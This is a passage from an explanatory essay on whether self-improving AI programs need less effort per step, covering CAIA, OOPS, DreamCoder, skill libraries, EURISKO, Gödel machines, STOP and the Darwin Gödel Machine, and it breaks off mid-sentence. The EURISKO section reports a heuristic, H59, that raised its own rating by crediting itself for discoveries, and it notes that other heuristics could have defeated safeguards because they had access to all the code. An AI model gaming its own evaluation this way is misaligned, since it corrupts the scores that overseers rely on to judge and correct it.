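*A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (Pitrat, 2008) lists five agents in CAIA, of which the three most important are MALICE, MONITOR and MANAGER. MALICE is a general solver for constraint problems, which means it finds values that satisfy a set of conditions. MONITOR watches over MALICE's work. MANAGER chooses tasks, invents new problems, runs experiments, looks for anomalies in the results and gathers the information needed to find bugs. CAIA once worked for several weeks without human help.

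*Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?* (Quinqueton, 2022) describes three ways MALICE can solve a problem. MALICE can reason its way to a solution with very little trial and error, as a person might. It can write a search program for the problem, compile it and run it. It can also reason as far as it can, then write a search program for the remaining possibilities. These search programs serve a similar purpose to a specialiser's output, since each is made for a single known problem.

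Reasoning can save a lot of computation. Sabah gives the example of finding positive integers *m* and *n*, both below 10^18, such that 4*m* + 3*n*² = 817,401,078,957,542,034. Trying every *n* would take 10^18 steps, and noticing that *n*² must also be below 10^18 reduces this to a billion. CAIA needs no search. Since 4*m* and the total are even, 3*n*² is even, so *n* is even and *n*² is a multiple of 4. The left side is therefore a multiple of 4, but the right side is not, so the equation has no solution.

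In another puzzle, which Quinqueton takes from Pitrat's blog, CAIA has to find positive whole numbers with A × B = 311,850 × P and A² + B² = C², where P is prime. It first looks for symmetries, meaning ways of swapping the unknowns that leave the conditions unchanged, and it treats that search as one more problem to solve by its usual method. It finds that A and B can be swapped, so it adds the condition that B is no larger than A. It then proves that P must be 2. With the added condition, it has 90 pairs to check instead of 180. Two of them work, 825 with 756 and 1,155 with 540.

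Finding the symmetry is part of solving the puzzle, the general solver can do it, and the result makes the rest of the solving easier. This satisfies, on a small scale, the first three premises of the argument for falling effort. The fourth doesn't follow, because the new condition halves the work on this puzzle but leaves the solver no better at finding the next symmetry. A mathematician's proof of the same result is shorter and involves no backtracking, but it needs three new variables. Pitrat found CAIA's solution clearer. Quinqueton sees a difference in kind here, since people readily invent objects just for a proof.

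### How much of itself did CAIA write?

CAIA translates all its declarative knowledge into C. According to Sabah, the result is 450,000 lines, none written by Pitrat, that developed from earlier versions of themselves over 25 years. In *From CAIA to RefPerSys*, Starynkevitch (2020) counted 506,160 lines of C in a published copy and also describes them all as generated. Using a standard cost estimator, he estimated that writing that much code by hand would take 138 person-years.

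Neither the number of lines nor the estimate measures how much human work CAIA saved. Starynkevitch also mentions a rule of thumb that a good programmer writes about 30,000 lines a year, and at that rate the same code would take 17 person-years, an eighth of the estimate. Generated code can also be far longer than code a person would write for the same purpose. More importantly, every compiler generates all the machine code of the programs it translates without designing them, and much of the knowledge behind CAIA's C code came from Pitrat.

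Yseop, a software company, gives a much smaller figure in *Seminar with Jacques Pitrat the father of symbolic AI*, its account of a talk by Pitrat, reporting that CAIA had programmed about 15 per cent of its own modules. The first figure probably counts everything that CAIA translated into C, and the second only the modules whose content it worked out itself. If so, the second is the better measure of how much of Pitrat's job CAIA had taken over.

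CAIA also depended on outside software. Pitrat acknowledged that it used two programs it had not written, the GCC compiler and the Linux operating system. He told Starynkevitch that he didn't depend much on GCC, because CAIA used only a small part of the C language. Starynkevitch checked and found that compiling CAIA used about 80 per cent of GCC's optimisation passes, and he estimated that CAIA would lose perhaps 30 per cent of its performance without them. GCC has about 5.6 million lines of source code, eleven times as many as CAIA.

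### What still needed Pitrat

According to Yseop, CAIA could solve 230 families of problems by the time of the seminar. Whenever Pitrat took on a new problem, he tried to add rules, and more often meta-rules, that would solve it without breaking what already worked. CAIA then used the new meta-rules to rewrite some of its existing modules. Pitrat still supplied the ideas, but one good idea could improve many modules that he would otherwise have had to edit by hand.

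Pitrat expected the effort to fall eventually. In a 1995 passage that Porcheron quotes, he predicted that progress would be slow at first, but that every advance would speed up later ones. The aim was for AI to do most of the work of building its own final form. He also stressed that it was extremely difficult to find the smallest set of metaknowledge about learning that would start this process. Like Yudkowsky, he expected the acceleration to come only after a threshold that existing programs had not reached.

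At a talk in Montpellier in 1986, he had suggested measuring progress by a half-life, the time it takes for declarative rules to replace half of the ordinary instructions left in a program. Quinqueton, who recalls the suggestion, gives no measured values, and even a steady half-life would mean rising effort per instruction. If a program starts with 8,000 instructions and the half-life is a year, the first year removes 4,000, the second 2,000 and the third 1,000, so each instruction takes twice as long to replace as in the year before. The time per instruction would fall only if each half-life were less than half as long as the one before.

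Sabah reports that Pitrat, after decades of work, expected his hopes to be fulfilled only in the very long term, and spoke of a hundred years. Pitrat did not say that progress had already begun to accelerate. A slow start followed by rapid progress would fit his forecast, but so would steady or rising effort per step, and no one seems to have recorded how much work his successive versions took. His circumstances may also have slowed him down. Sabah says he complained that universities reward frequent publication over large experimental systems, and that a researcher needs to spend at least half their time on such a system to master it.

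Starynkevitch and Chakravarti also recall that Pitrat's computer sometimes ran MACISTE or CAIA for weeks at a time. A bigger team would not necessarily have finished much sooner. Starynkevitch compares bootstrapped development to a staircase, where each new feature helps to generate the next version, which then receives another feature. Since each step depends on the one below it, he thinks a bootstrapped AI takes a minimum time to develop that nobody can shorten.

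Starynkevitch and his collaborators started again in another language, C++, for RefPerSys, their successor to CAIA, and in March 2020 only some of its code was machine-generated. They kept Pitrat's ideas but did not reuse most of the tools that his system had built for itself. Starynkevitch considers the way CAIA handled memory a design mistake, which may partly explain why they started again.

### Chiang's objection from compilers

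Ted Chiang compared AI to compilers in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, 2021). The essay examines the fear of an intelligence explosion, according to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Because bootstrapping can improve a compiler only so much, Chiang saw no reason to expect more from AI. But he accepted that human civilisation as a whole improves itself recursively, because its inventions help people to invent more.

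Chiang is right about compilers, but his argument about B1, B2 and B3 depends on the source staying the same. A compiler applies only the optimisations programmed into it, whereas a system that learns can finish a round with something it didn't have at the start. The next round may then produce a different result, so Chiang's comparison doesn't prove that self-improvement levels off in general.

AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so training the network on those moves and on the results of the games improved it. The improved network then guided the next search. The program started with only the rules and by 2017 had become the best Go player in the world. Porcheron cites it as an application of Pitrat's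 ideas outside the kind of AI Pitrat worked on.

But people had designed the learning method, and it stayed the same throughout. Learning let AlphaGo Zero keep improving at Go past the point where a compiler would have stopped, but however strong it became, it could not have helped to write AlphaZero, the more general program that later mastered chess and shogi (Japanese chess) too. Coding models come closer to being able to build their successors, because they learn to write programs.

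In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents working in parallel built a C compiler. The agents wrote the source code of a new compiler, which is the part of the loop that a compiler cannot do for itself. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). Lattner described AI coding as automating implementation, and concluded that this makes design and stewardship more important. Since people have been writing C compilers for half a century, an agent can build one largely from known techniques. A better test of Chiang's view would be whether such agents can find a method of compiling that nobody had taught them, and then use it to find the next one with less work.

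## When reusing earlier solutions saves work and when it adds work

The simplest thing a learning program can carry from one round to the next is a solution that worked. In library learning, the program stores solved pieces as named routines and builds later solutions from them. Programmers also reuse routines, such as one that sorts a list, but they usually know which one to call. A program that searches for its solutions may have to consider every routine it has stored, so a library can lengthen the search as well as shorten it.

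### How a library changes the size of a search

Suppose a program tries every sequence of *d* building blocks, chosen from *b* kinds. There are *b*^*d* sequences, so ten kinds and a length of 8 give 100 million candidates. Now suppose the program learns five routines that each do the work of several blocks, so that a solution needs only four pieces. Each place now has 15 possible pieces instead of 10, but there are only about 51,000 candidates. If the program had stored 500 routines to shorten the solution to four pieces, there would be about 68 billion candidates.

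| Library | Choices at each place | Length of solution | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 100 million |
| 5 routines that halve the length | 15 | 4 | 50,625 |
| 90 routines that halve the length | 100 | 4 | 100 million |
| 500 routines that halve the length | 510 | 4 | 68 billion |
| 5 routines that save one block | 15 | 7 | 171 million |
| 5 routines that don't help | 15 | 8 | 2.6 billion |

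A library that halves the length of the solution stops reducing the number of candidates when it reaches 90 routines. If the library shortens the solution by only one block, three routines still reduce the number of candidates, but a fourth raises it above 100 million.

The last row shows how much work irrelevant routines can add. Suppose the five routines halve the length of the solutions to some problems and don't help with the rest. The library then lowers the average number of candidates only if it helps with at least 96 per cent of the problems, because each failure adds so many candidates. The program can limit this extra work by dividing its time equally between a search that uses the library and one that ignores it. It then tries at most twice as many candidates as the shorter of the two searches would alone, and the library only has to help with slightly more than half of the problems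 to lower the average.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, applied a similar division of time to a whole series of problems. His method, OOPS for short, dates from 2002. It searches for programs, and gives each candidate a share of the running time equal to its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its instructions. Short programs made of likely instructions therefore get the most time. For each new problem, OOPS goes through the following steps:

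1. It sets a small limit on the total time.
2. It spends up to half of that time on programs that begin with the latest successful program, testing them only on the new problem.
3. It spends up to half on fresh programs, which have to solve all the problems so far. They may call earlier programs, or copy and edit them.
4. If neither search succeeds, it doubles the limit and repeats both.
5. When a program succeeds, OOPS stores it permanently and moves on to the next problem.

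An extension of the latest program doesn't need testing on the old problems, because the stored part solves those without reaching the new instructions. Schmidhuber showed that OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal search with the same probabilities. Splitting the time, doubling the limit and undoing the effects of failed programs can each double the search time.

His main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A very short recursive program, one that calls itself on a smaller version of the same problem, can produce all of these solutions. OOPS could not get past three disks in a week of searching directly for such a program.

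Schmidhuber then had OOPS practice on an easier task, writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos for each *n* from 1 to 30. This task also has a short recursive solution. With this practice, OOPS found a general Hanoi program, and it finished all sixty problems in about four days.

| Problem | Steps used, approximately | How OOPS solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 one, 1 two | 480,000 | First program |
| 2 of each | 10 million | Extended the last program |
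| 3 of each | 90 million | Extended it again |
| 4 of each | 2.8 billion | Extended it again |
| 5 of each | 150 million | Extended it again |
| 6 of each | 28 billion | Fresh program that works for any number |
| 7 to 30 of each | 20,000 for all 24 problems | Same program |
| 1 disk | 450 | A single instruction |
| 2 disks | 230 billion | Fresh program |
| 3 disks | 280 billion | Fresh program that works for any number |
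| 4 to 30 disks | 140 billion for all 27 problems | Same program |

The work per problem rose steeply, with one interruption, until OOPS found a general program, and then fell to almost nothing. Most of the 140 billion steps at the end carried out the moves. This pattern resembles the slow start and sudden acceleration that Pitrat predicted for AI, but the problems in each series differed only in size, so one program could solve them all. The five earlier solutions also did not help OOPS find the general program for ones and twos.

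That general program did help with the Hanoi puzzle, although the Hanoi solver never calls it. The first three of the solver's ten instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier program, including those that define a procedure and make it call itself. Needing these three extra instructions makes the solver about 330 times less likely, but they make the other seven about 690,000 times more likely, a net gain of about 2,100 times. Compared with a search in which all instructions start out equally likely, the gain is about 1,000 times. Schmidhuber gives the speed-up as "a factor of 1000 or so", enough to turn several years of searching into a few days. He calculated this from the probabilities, and the failed week-long search was too short to confirm it.

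After solving the practice problems, OOPS could find a solution that would have taken too much computation to find from its original starting point, as in cumulative deepening. But Schmidhuber had chosen those problems and raised the starting probabilities of some useful instructions. OOPS can't create a series of easier problems for itself, and he warned that a badly chosen series could take longer than solving the final problem directly.

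The number of instructions mattered even more than practice. OOPS had 73 instructions, but the essential part of the Hanoi program used seven. Schmidhuber calculated that with those seven alone, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without practice. He also expected useful pieces of old code to become harder to find as OOPS stored more programs, so much of its later learning would be about how to use what it already had.

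### DreamCoder learns what to store and when to use it

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a later system that learns which routines to keep and which to try first by repeating a cycle of solving, compressing and training.

In the solving stage, DreamCoder searches for programs that fit a few input-output examples. It then looks for patterns that its solutions share. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number, for example, both apply an operation to each item in turn. DreamCoder can store that pattern as a routine and use it with any operation. Differences in how the two programs are written may hide the pattern, so DreamCoder compares equivalent versions of each. There are about 10^14 of these in this example, but representing them compactly lets it finish in minutes. DreamCoder adds a new routine only if it shortens the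 solutions by more than it lengthens the library.

In the training stage, a neural network learns to predict which routines a problem is likely to need. It trains on earlier solutions and on problems that DreamCoder generates by combining its routines at random. Ellis and colleagues use the same search formula to explain how the library and the network complement each other. The library makes solutions shorter but adds choices at every place, and the network rules out most of those choices. If a network could narrow the 510 choices in the fourth row of the first table to 15, the 68 billion candidates would shrink back to about 51,000.

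On one set of list problems, DreamCoder learned to pick out items that meet a condition, used that to find the largest item, used that to find the *n*th largest, and finally learned to sort. It found its sorting program, which makes five function calls, in less than ten minutes. Written in the original building blocks, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

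DreamCoder was also tested on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition. Before learning, it solved 3.7 per cent of them within ten minutes each, and its successful searches took 235 seconds on average. After practising on 128 other problems, it solved 79.6 per cent, in an average of 40 seconds.

The researchers tested one version of DreamCoder without compression and another without the neural network. The complete system solved the most unseen problems in every domain. Its lead was largest in drawing pictures and building block towers, where it solved nearly everything and no alternative solved more than 60 per cent. It also beat versions that stored whole solutions without compressing them, so the contents of a library matter as well as having one.

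Compression helped much less in a test of DreamCoder on easier puzzles from ARC, a collection of visual reasoning problems. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) reports that the neural network doubled the number of solved puzzles, while the learned routines added only a few, and performance sometimes fell in later rounds. One likely reason is that the starting language already contained powerful routines, which left fewer useful ones to discover. Compression could help much more in the sorting example because it started from simple building blocks.

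DreamCoder's cycle makes it better at solving problems, but its methods of compressing and training stay as its programmers wrote them. The tests don't measure whether each round of library-building takes less work than the last.

### Skill libraries for language-model agents

A language model can write routines in an ordinary programming language, or as plain instructions, without a specially designed search. Many agents now keep such routines in a skill library and retrieve them for similar tasks. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), Zhiruo Wang and colleagues had an agent turn successful series of clicks and keystrokes into small programs, such as one that searches a shop for a product. The agent kept a program only if it worked when tested. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the agent took 11 to 15 per cent fewer steps than other agents and succeeded more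 often.

*SkillWeaver* (2025), by Boyuan Zheng and colleagues, lets agents explore a website and practise on it before getting any tasks. Their success rate on WebArena rose by about 32 per cent in relative terms. Weaker agents gained up to 54 per cent when they used skills written by stronger ones, so one system's work can save effort for another.

*SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents without skills, agents given carefully prepared skills and agents that write their own. The prepared skills raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points, but the self-written ones didn't raise it. An agent that can use good skills but can't reliably write them still depends on someone else for its next improvement.

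Even when skills improve the results, reuse may not be the reason. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that use language models to solve mathematical problems. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are smaller proven results that may be useful in other proofs. It had produced more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were available to the model in successful attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

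The other system, TroVE, writes 15 short programs for each question and chooses among their answers largely by majority vote. Five programs ignore the library, five create a new function and five use a stored one. Across 3,201 questions, TroVE ended up with 15 learned functions and successfully reused them three times (a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once).

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then tested both systems without reuse. LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer of 12 problems when it could share nothing between them. When TroVE could no longer use its library but still wrote 15 programs per question, it did better in three of the four subjects tested, significantly so in two, and slightly worse in geometry. The researchers attribute most of the original gains to other features, such as retrying failed steps and voting among many answers.

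A lemma might still help as a model to adapt. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, looked for adapted lemmas by counting how many of a lemma's words would have to be removed or replaced for the rest to appear, in order, in a proof. LEGO-Prover did adapt the lemmas it retrieved. But the retrieved lemmas were no more likely to turn up in two different proofs than lemmas it had never retrieved, which suggests that each was useful for only one problem.

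The same study compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model for a proof directly. LEGO-Prover did better with two of three models when both methods made the same number of attempts. But each of its attempts cost about 6 times as much, or 14 times with o3-mini, because it also built and revised its library.

| Model and share of the test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
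|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, a fifth | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, a tenth | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover's advantage over Draft-Sketch-Prove disappeared when both used the same amount of compute. A library might need many attempts before it becomes useful, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove enough extra attempts to match LEGO-Prover's total compute. Draft-Sketch-Prove still did about as well or better.

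These results don't rule out useful libraries in other settings. The models are older than those in the newest agents, and only a few of the problems may have had anything in common. The 2024 study suggests that the questions given to TroVE were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already contained most of what the questions had in common. An agent that visits the same website every day has more chances to reuse its work. But the studies show that a higher score is weak evidence of reuse unless the comparison method gets the same budget and someone checks whether the stored routines appear in later solutions.

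### When learned rules slow the solver down

Researchers met this difficulty long before language models. In the late 1980s Steven Minton worked on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for guiding its own search. PRODIGY had to check its rules whenever it made a decision, and with enough of them the checking could take longer than the search they were meant to shorten. Minton called this the utility problem. He defined the value of a rule as

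utility = average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies − average cost of checking it.

Suppose a rule takes 3 milliseconds to check and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies, which happens at one decision in fifty. It saves an average of 2 milliseconds per decision but takes 3 to check, so it slows PRODIGY by an average of 1 millisecond per decision. Two hundred such rules would add an average of 200 milliseconds per decision, even though each rule is correct and sometimes helps.

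Minton's remedy was to simplify the rules so that they took less time to check, estimate from experience how useful each one was, and discard those that took more time than they saved. In his tests, this selective learning made PRODIGY faster overall. But the estimates depend on the problems PRODIGY has already worked on, so if the type of problem changes, a discarded rule can become useful or a retained one useless.

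Even a single rule can add more work than it saves. Soar, another general problem solver, saves the result of each subproblem as a new rule, or chunk. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (1990), Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described chunks that took more work to check than the original problem-solving had. Checking whether a chunk applies can itself require a search through many combinations of facts. With five conditions and ten candidate facts for each, there can be 100,000 combinations.

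One solution was to restrict how Soar could represent facts, so that each condition had only one candidate fact to match. Checking five conditions then takes about five operations. The restriction removed the chunks that took a lot of work to match, but the remaining ones were less general, so Soar could need more of them to cover the same situations.

In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993), Robert Doorenbos improved the procedure that finds applicable rules so that it could skip many irrelevant ones. Two systems could then learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down much. A large library therefore need not be slow to search, but faster searching doesn't make the rules more useful.

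LEGO-Prover's retrieval step selects a few lemmas for each problem so that the model doesn't have to read thousands. But it can also prevent reuse, because for some problems it selects only lemmas that it selects for no other problem. A better selection method might fix this if the library contains lemmas general enough to help with several problems.

### When a stored routine pays for itself

Minton's formula leaves out the work of producing a rule in the first place. Sunehag includes it by comparing complete plans over a series of future tasks. Suppose a stored component costs *C* to acquire, saves *s* units of work per task and needs *u* units of upkeep per task, which covers storage and maintenance. After *H* tasks, keeping it has paid off if

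*H* × (*s* − *u*) > *C*.

A reusable component can recover the work of building it only if it saves more work per task than its upkeep takes. If it takes 300 units of work to build, saves 5 units per task and needs 2 units of upkeep per task, it breaks even after 100 tasks. The comparison also has to include the work of deciding what to keep.

DreamCoder's text-editing results allow a rough estimate of when training saves more processor time than it uses. The estimate assumes that every search runs on one processor and stops after ten minutes if it fails. Including failures, the average problem took about 587 seconds before learning and 154 afterwards, a saving of 433 seconds. Training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, so the savings would match the training time after roughly 4,000 to 20,000 problems, ignoring upkeep. Besides saving time, learning let DreamCoder solve many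 problems it could not solve before.

Sunehag points out that a routine chosen because it reduces work on a set of training tasks may not help with later ones. He also considers a component that saves one unit of work on each of tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that its uses become rarer. If upkeep takes 0.02 units per task, then after 100 tasks the component has saved 7 units and upkeep has taken 2, but after 1,000 tasks it has saved only 10 and upkeep has taken 20. A program that keeps moving on to new kinds of problem therefore has to discard old routines as well as store new ones.

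## Programs that change their own method of improvement

DreamCoder adds routines to its library, but it can't revise the way it learns them. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived a program that could. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics with 243 heuristics, rules of thumb that suggested which concepts to define and which to investigate. Starting from sets and lists, AM arrived at numbers and then at prime numbers. Its success rate eventually fell, apparently because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it had reached. Lenat decided that his new program, EURISKO, would explore heuristics as well.

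### Heuristics that alter heuristics

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stores all its knowledge, from numbers to warships, as records with named slots. A heuristic's record has slots for its conditions, its actions, and its worth to the program, rated from 0 to 1,000. Since a heuristic is the same kind of record as a mathematical operation, a heuristic that alters operations can also alter heuristics.

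In one case, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Following a second heuristic, which was to generalise any operation with a good record, EURISKO replaced an AND with an OR in the quick test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. After testing them, it kept one that forbids replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and a variant of another.

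For years, changing a heuristic almost always produced a useless one. AM had succeeded by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code. Lisp suits mathematics so well that an altered definition often describes another sensible concept. Replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets, for instance, gives a list of lists. But the conditions or actions of a heuristic could run to more than a page, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat gradually divided them among dozens of more specific slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO then began to produce valuable heuristics, and it created a new type of slot for about every seven of them. Lenat and Brown therefore give representation a crucial role in discovery in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

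EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament built about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO simulated battles between variant fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of its designs illegal or useless. Most of its general heuristics still held, such as one that favours nearly extreme solutions over fully extreme ones. EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships.

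The second victory suggests that heuristics from one problem saved work on the next. But Lenat's total of 1,300 processor-hours isn't broken down by year, so we can't tell how much. The total also leaves out his own work. About every twelve hours of running, he removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked, for roughly a hundred reviews in all. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent.

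Improvements to the method took more computer time than ordinary discoveries. In mathematics, EURISKO found about 200 interesting concepts in 500 hours, including 11 heuristics and 7 new types of slot. Lenat estimated that it spent about a quarter of its time trying to produce these two kinds. If that proportion held for the whole run, each one took about 7 hours, compared with 2 hours for any other interesting concept. He explains that testing a heuristic can require the program to create and test a dozen ordinary concepts. A heuristic therefore has to save a good deal of later work to make up for the time spent finding it, and Lenat did not measure whether these did.

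### Why EURISKO's progress faded

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat did not see this at first. Other heuristics could have defeated any ordinary safeguard because they had access to all of EURISKO's code, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program out of their reach. Sunehag's criterion for recursive gain keeps the evaluator fixed, which rules out gains like H59's.

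Lenat had also made EURISKO's main control loop editable, but the program's attempts to change it always caused bugs. EURISKO could revise many of its rules of thumb, but it depended on Lenat for the code that selected and ran them.

Each new subject also required a lot of human work. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand for Traveller, and mathematics began with about 200. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox say in LessWrong's article on EURISKO that this requirement greatly limited the program and led Lenat to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts. Even if a program's method improves within one subject, the next subject can take just as much preparation.

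Ken Haase of MIT partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO to find out what had stopped them. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argues that a discovery program stalls unless it can build further concepts from its new ones. For example, ten concepts give 100 ordered pairs to combine. If each pair yields a new concept that the program can also combine, the next round has 110 concepts and 12,100 pairs. Otherwise, the program runs out of pairs after the first 100.

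AM's route to prime numbers passed this test. It found that some factorisations are pairs, defined those as a new concept, and could then use the concept in other definitions. Its step from lists to numbers failed the test. For that step, AM used a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that only the length mattered. The heuristic could recognise only a few simple ways of altering lists, and the symbols it produced had no structure for it to work on. AM used it only once. Haase's explanation is persuasive for this heuristic, but he argues only that such failures contributed to AM's decline.

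Other researchers did little to test the competing explanations. Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had followed up on the causes of its successes and failures, and University of Edinburgh researchers noted that very little later work built on it. Lenat kept EURISKO's source code mostly to himself. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding both programs in public archives after Lenat's death in 2023, so researchers could now measure how much work each new heuristic took and how much it saved.

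### Rewriting only after a proof

In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber, who designed OOPS, proposes a much stricter rule for accepting changes. A program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, for example by saving more time on later tasks than the rewrite takes. He proves that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits of what a formal system can prove. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, because useful changes to a complex program rarely allow such a proof. Even a working one would not necessarily need less effort for each step, since proving that one rewrite is useful doesn't make the next proof easier to find.

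### An improver that improves itself

Programs based on language models replace the proof with a test. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) does this for a scaffold, which is the program around a language model that prompts it, runs its tools and checks its answers. The scaffold in this case is an "improver". It takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then gives the improver its own code as the program to improve:

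*I*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − 1) applied to (*û*, *I*(*t* − 1), *L*).

Here *I*(*t*) is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model and *û* scores an improver by how well it improves other programs. The seed improver revises itself to produce the first new improver, which then revises itself to produce the second. STOP can change the improver's code, but not the language model or the scoring method.

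With GPT-4 as the model, the improved improver produced significantly better programs than the seed improver did on a small set of tasks. GPT-4 proposed established search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which combine and alter the best candidates so far. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* does not call this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 never changes.

An improver may produce better programs simply because it uses more computation. If the seed calls the model 5 times to produce a program that scores 60, and its successor calls it 50 times to produce one that scores 70, the higher score doesn't establish recursive gain.

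STOP also assumes that an improver that is good at improving other programs will be good at improving itself. This assumption is plausible when both jobs consist of editing code, but later systems depend on it even more.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a coding agent that has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can change all its own Python code, including its prompts, its tools and the way it goes about a task. The language model, the benchmark and the procedure for choosing which agents to modify all stay fixed. Every round has four steps:

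1. The procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection, and having many modified versions already lowers it, but no agent's chance is zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test and proposes a feature to add.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a short test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

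The archive lets a poor change lead to a good one. In the run on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A version that always modified the latest working agent did worse, because each bad change made later improvements harder.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The agents could now view files by line, replace specific pieces of text, and have a language model choose the best of several attempts at a task. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant language model costs.

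The gain was partly specific to the benchmark used in the search. The best agent found using SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, but the best agent found using Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. Selecting the agents with the highest measured scores also tends to overstate progress. The gain was 24 points on the 50 Polyglot problems that guided the search, but 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

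### Comparison with a frozen improver

To test whether self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original agent making all the changes. The new agents could still become better at solving problems, but they never worked on their successors. They improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the earlier experiment, where new agents did work on their successors, the score kept rising.

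This comparison is better evidence than a rising score alone, since even a fixed program can raise its best score by trying enough changes. It shows that the modified agents found improvements that the original would have missed or taken longer to find. In the terms of the worked example, the tools raised productivity (*p* was above 1), while the tapering in the frozen version suggests that further improvements became harder to find (*d* was also above 1). We can't tell from the published scores whether productivity or difficulty grew faster.

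The average gain on SWE-bench was less than 0.4 points per new agent, but this average doesn't show whether progress slowed. It would be the same if the first 40 agents had added 20 points and the last 40 had added 10, although each point would have taken twice as many agents in the second half. A chart of the highest score so far can also mislead, because the line never goes down, however many agents fail between two successes.

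Rounds don't all take the same amount of computation either. An agent that makes several attempts at each problem calls the language model more often than one that makes a single attempt. The researchers also tested most SWE-bench agents on up to 60 problems, but promising ones on 200. A score that rises steadily with each round may therefore rise more and more slowly with each unit of computation.

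A test based on Sunehag's criterion would compare how much an early and a late agent each improve on themselves with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought more gains. They suspect that further progress will require more efficient use of computation and models that reason better.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents largely by their benchmark scores, on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using the family trees of agents from two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. For each agent, they compared the score that guided the search with the best score among its descendants. SICA always lets the best agent so far make the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*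 (2026).

The correlation between an agent's own score and its best descendant's score was between 0.27 and 0.44 on the two benchmarks, with more weight given to agents that had more tests. Squaring these figures shows that the first score accounted for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in the second. Some of the mismatch may arise because the tests were short and therefore noisy, and because agents with more descendants have more chances to produce a high scorer. But descendants inherit most of their ancestor's code, so one would expect a closer match if agents that code well were reliably good at self-improvement.

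Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They add up the tests that the whole clade has passed and divide by the number it has taken:

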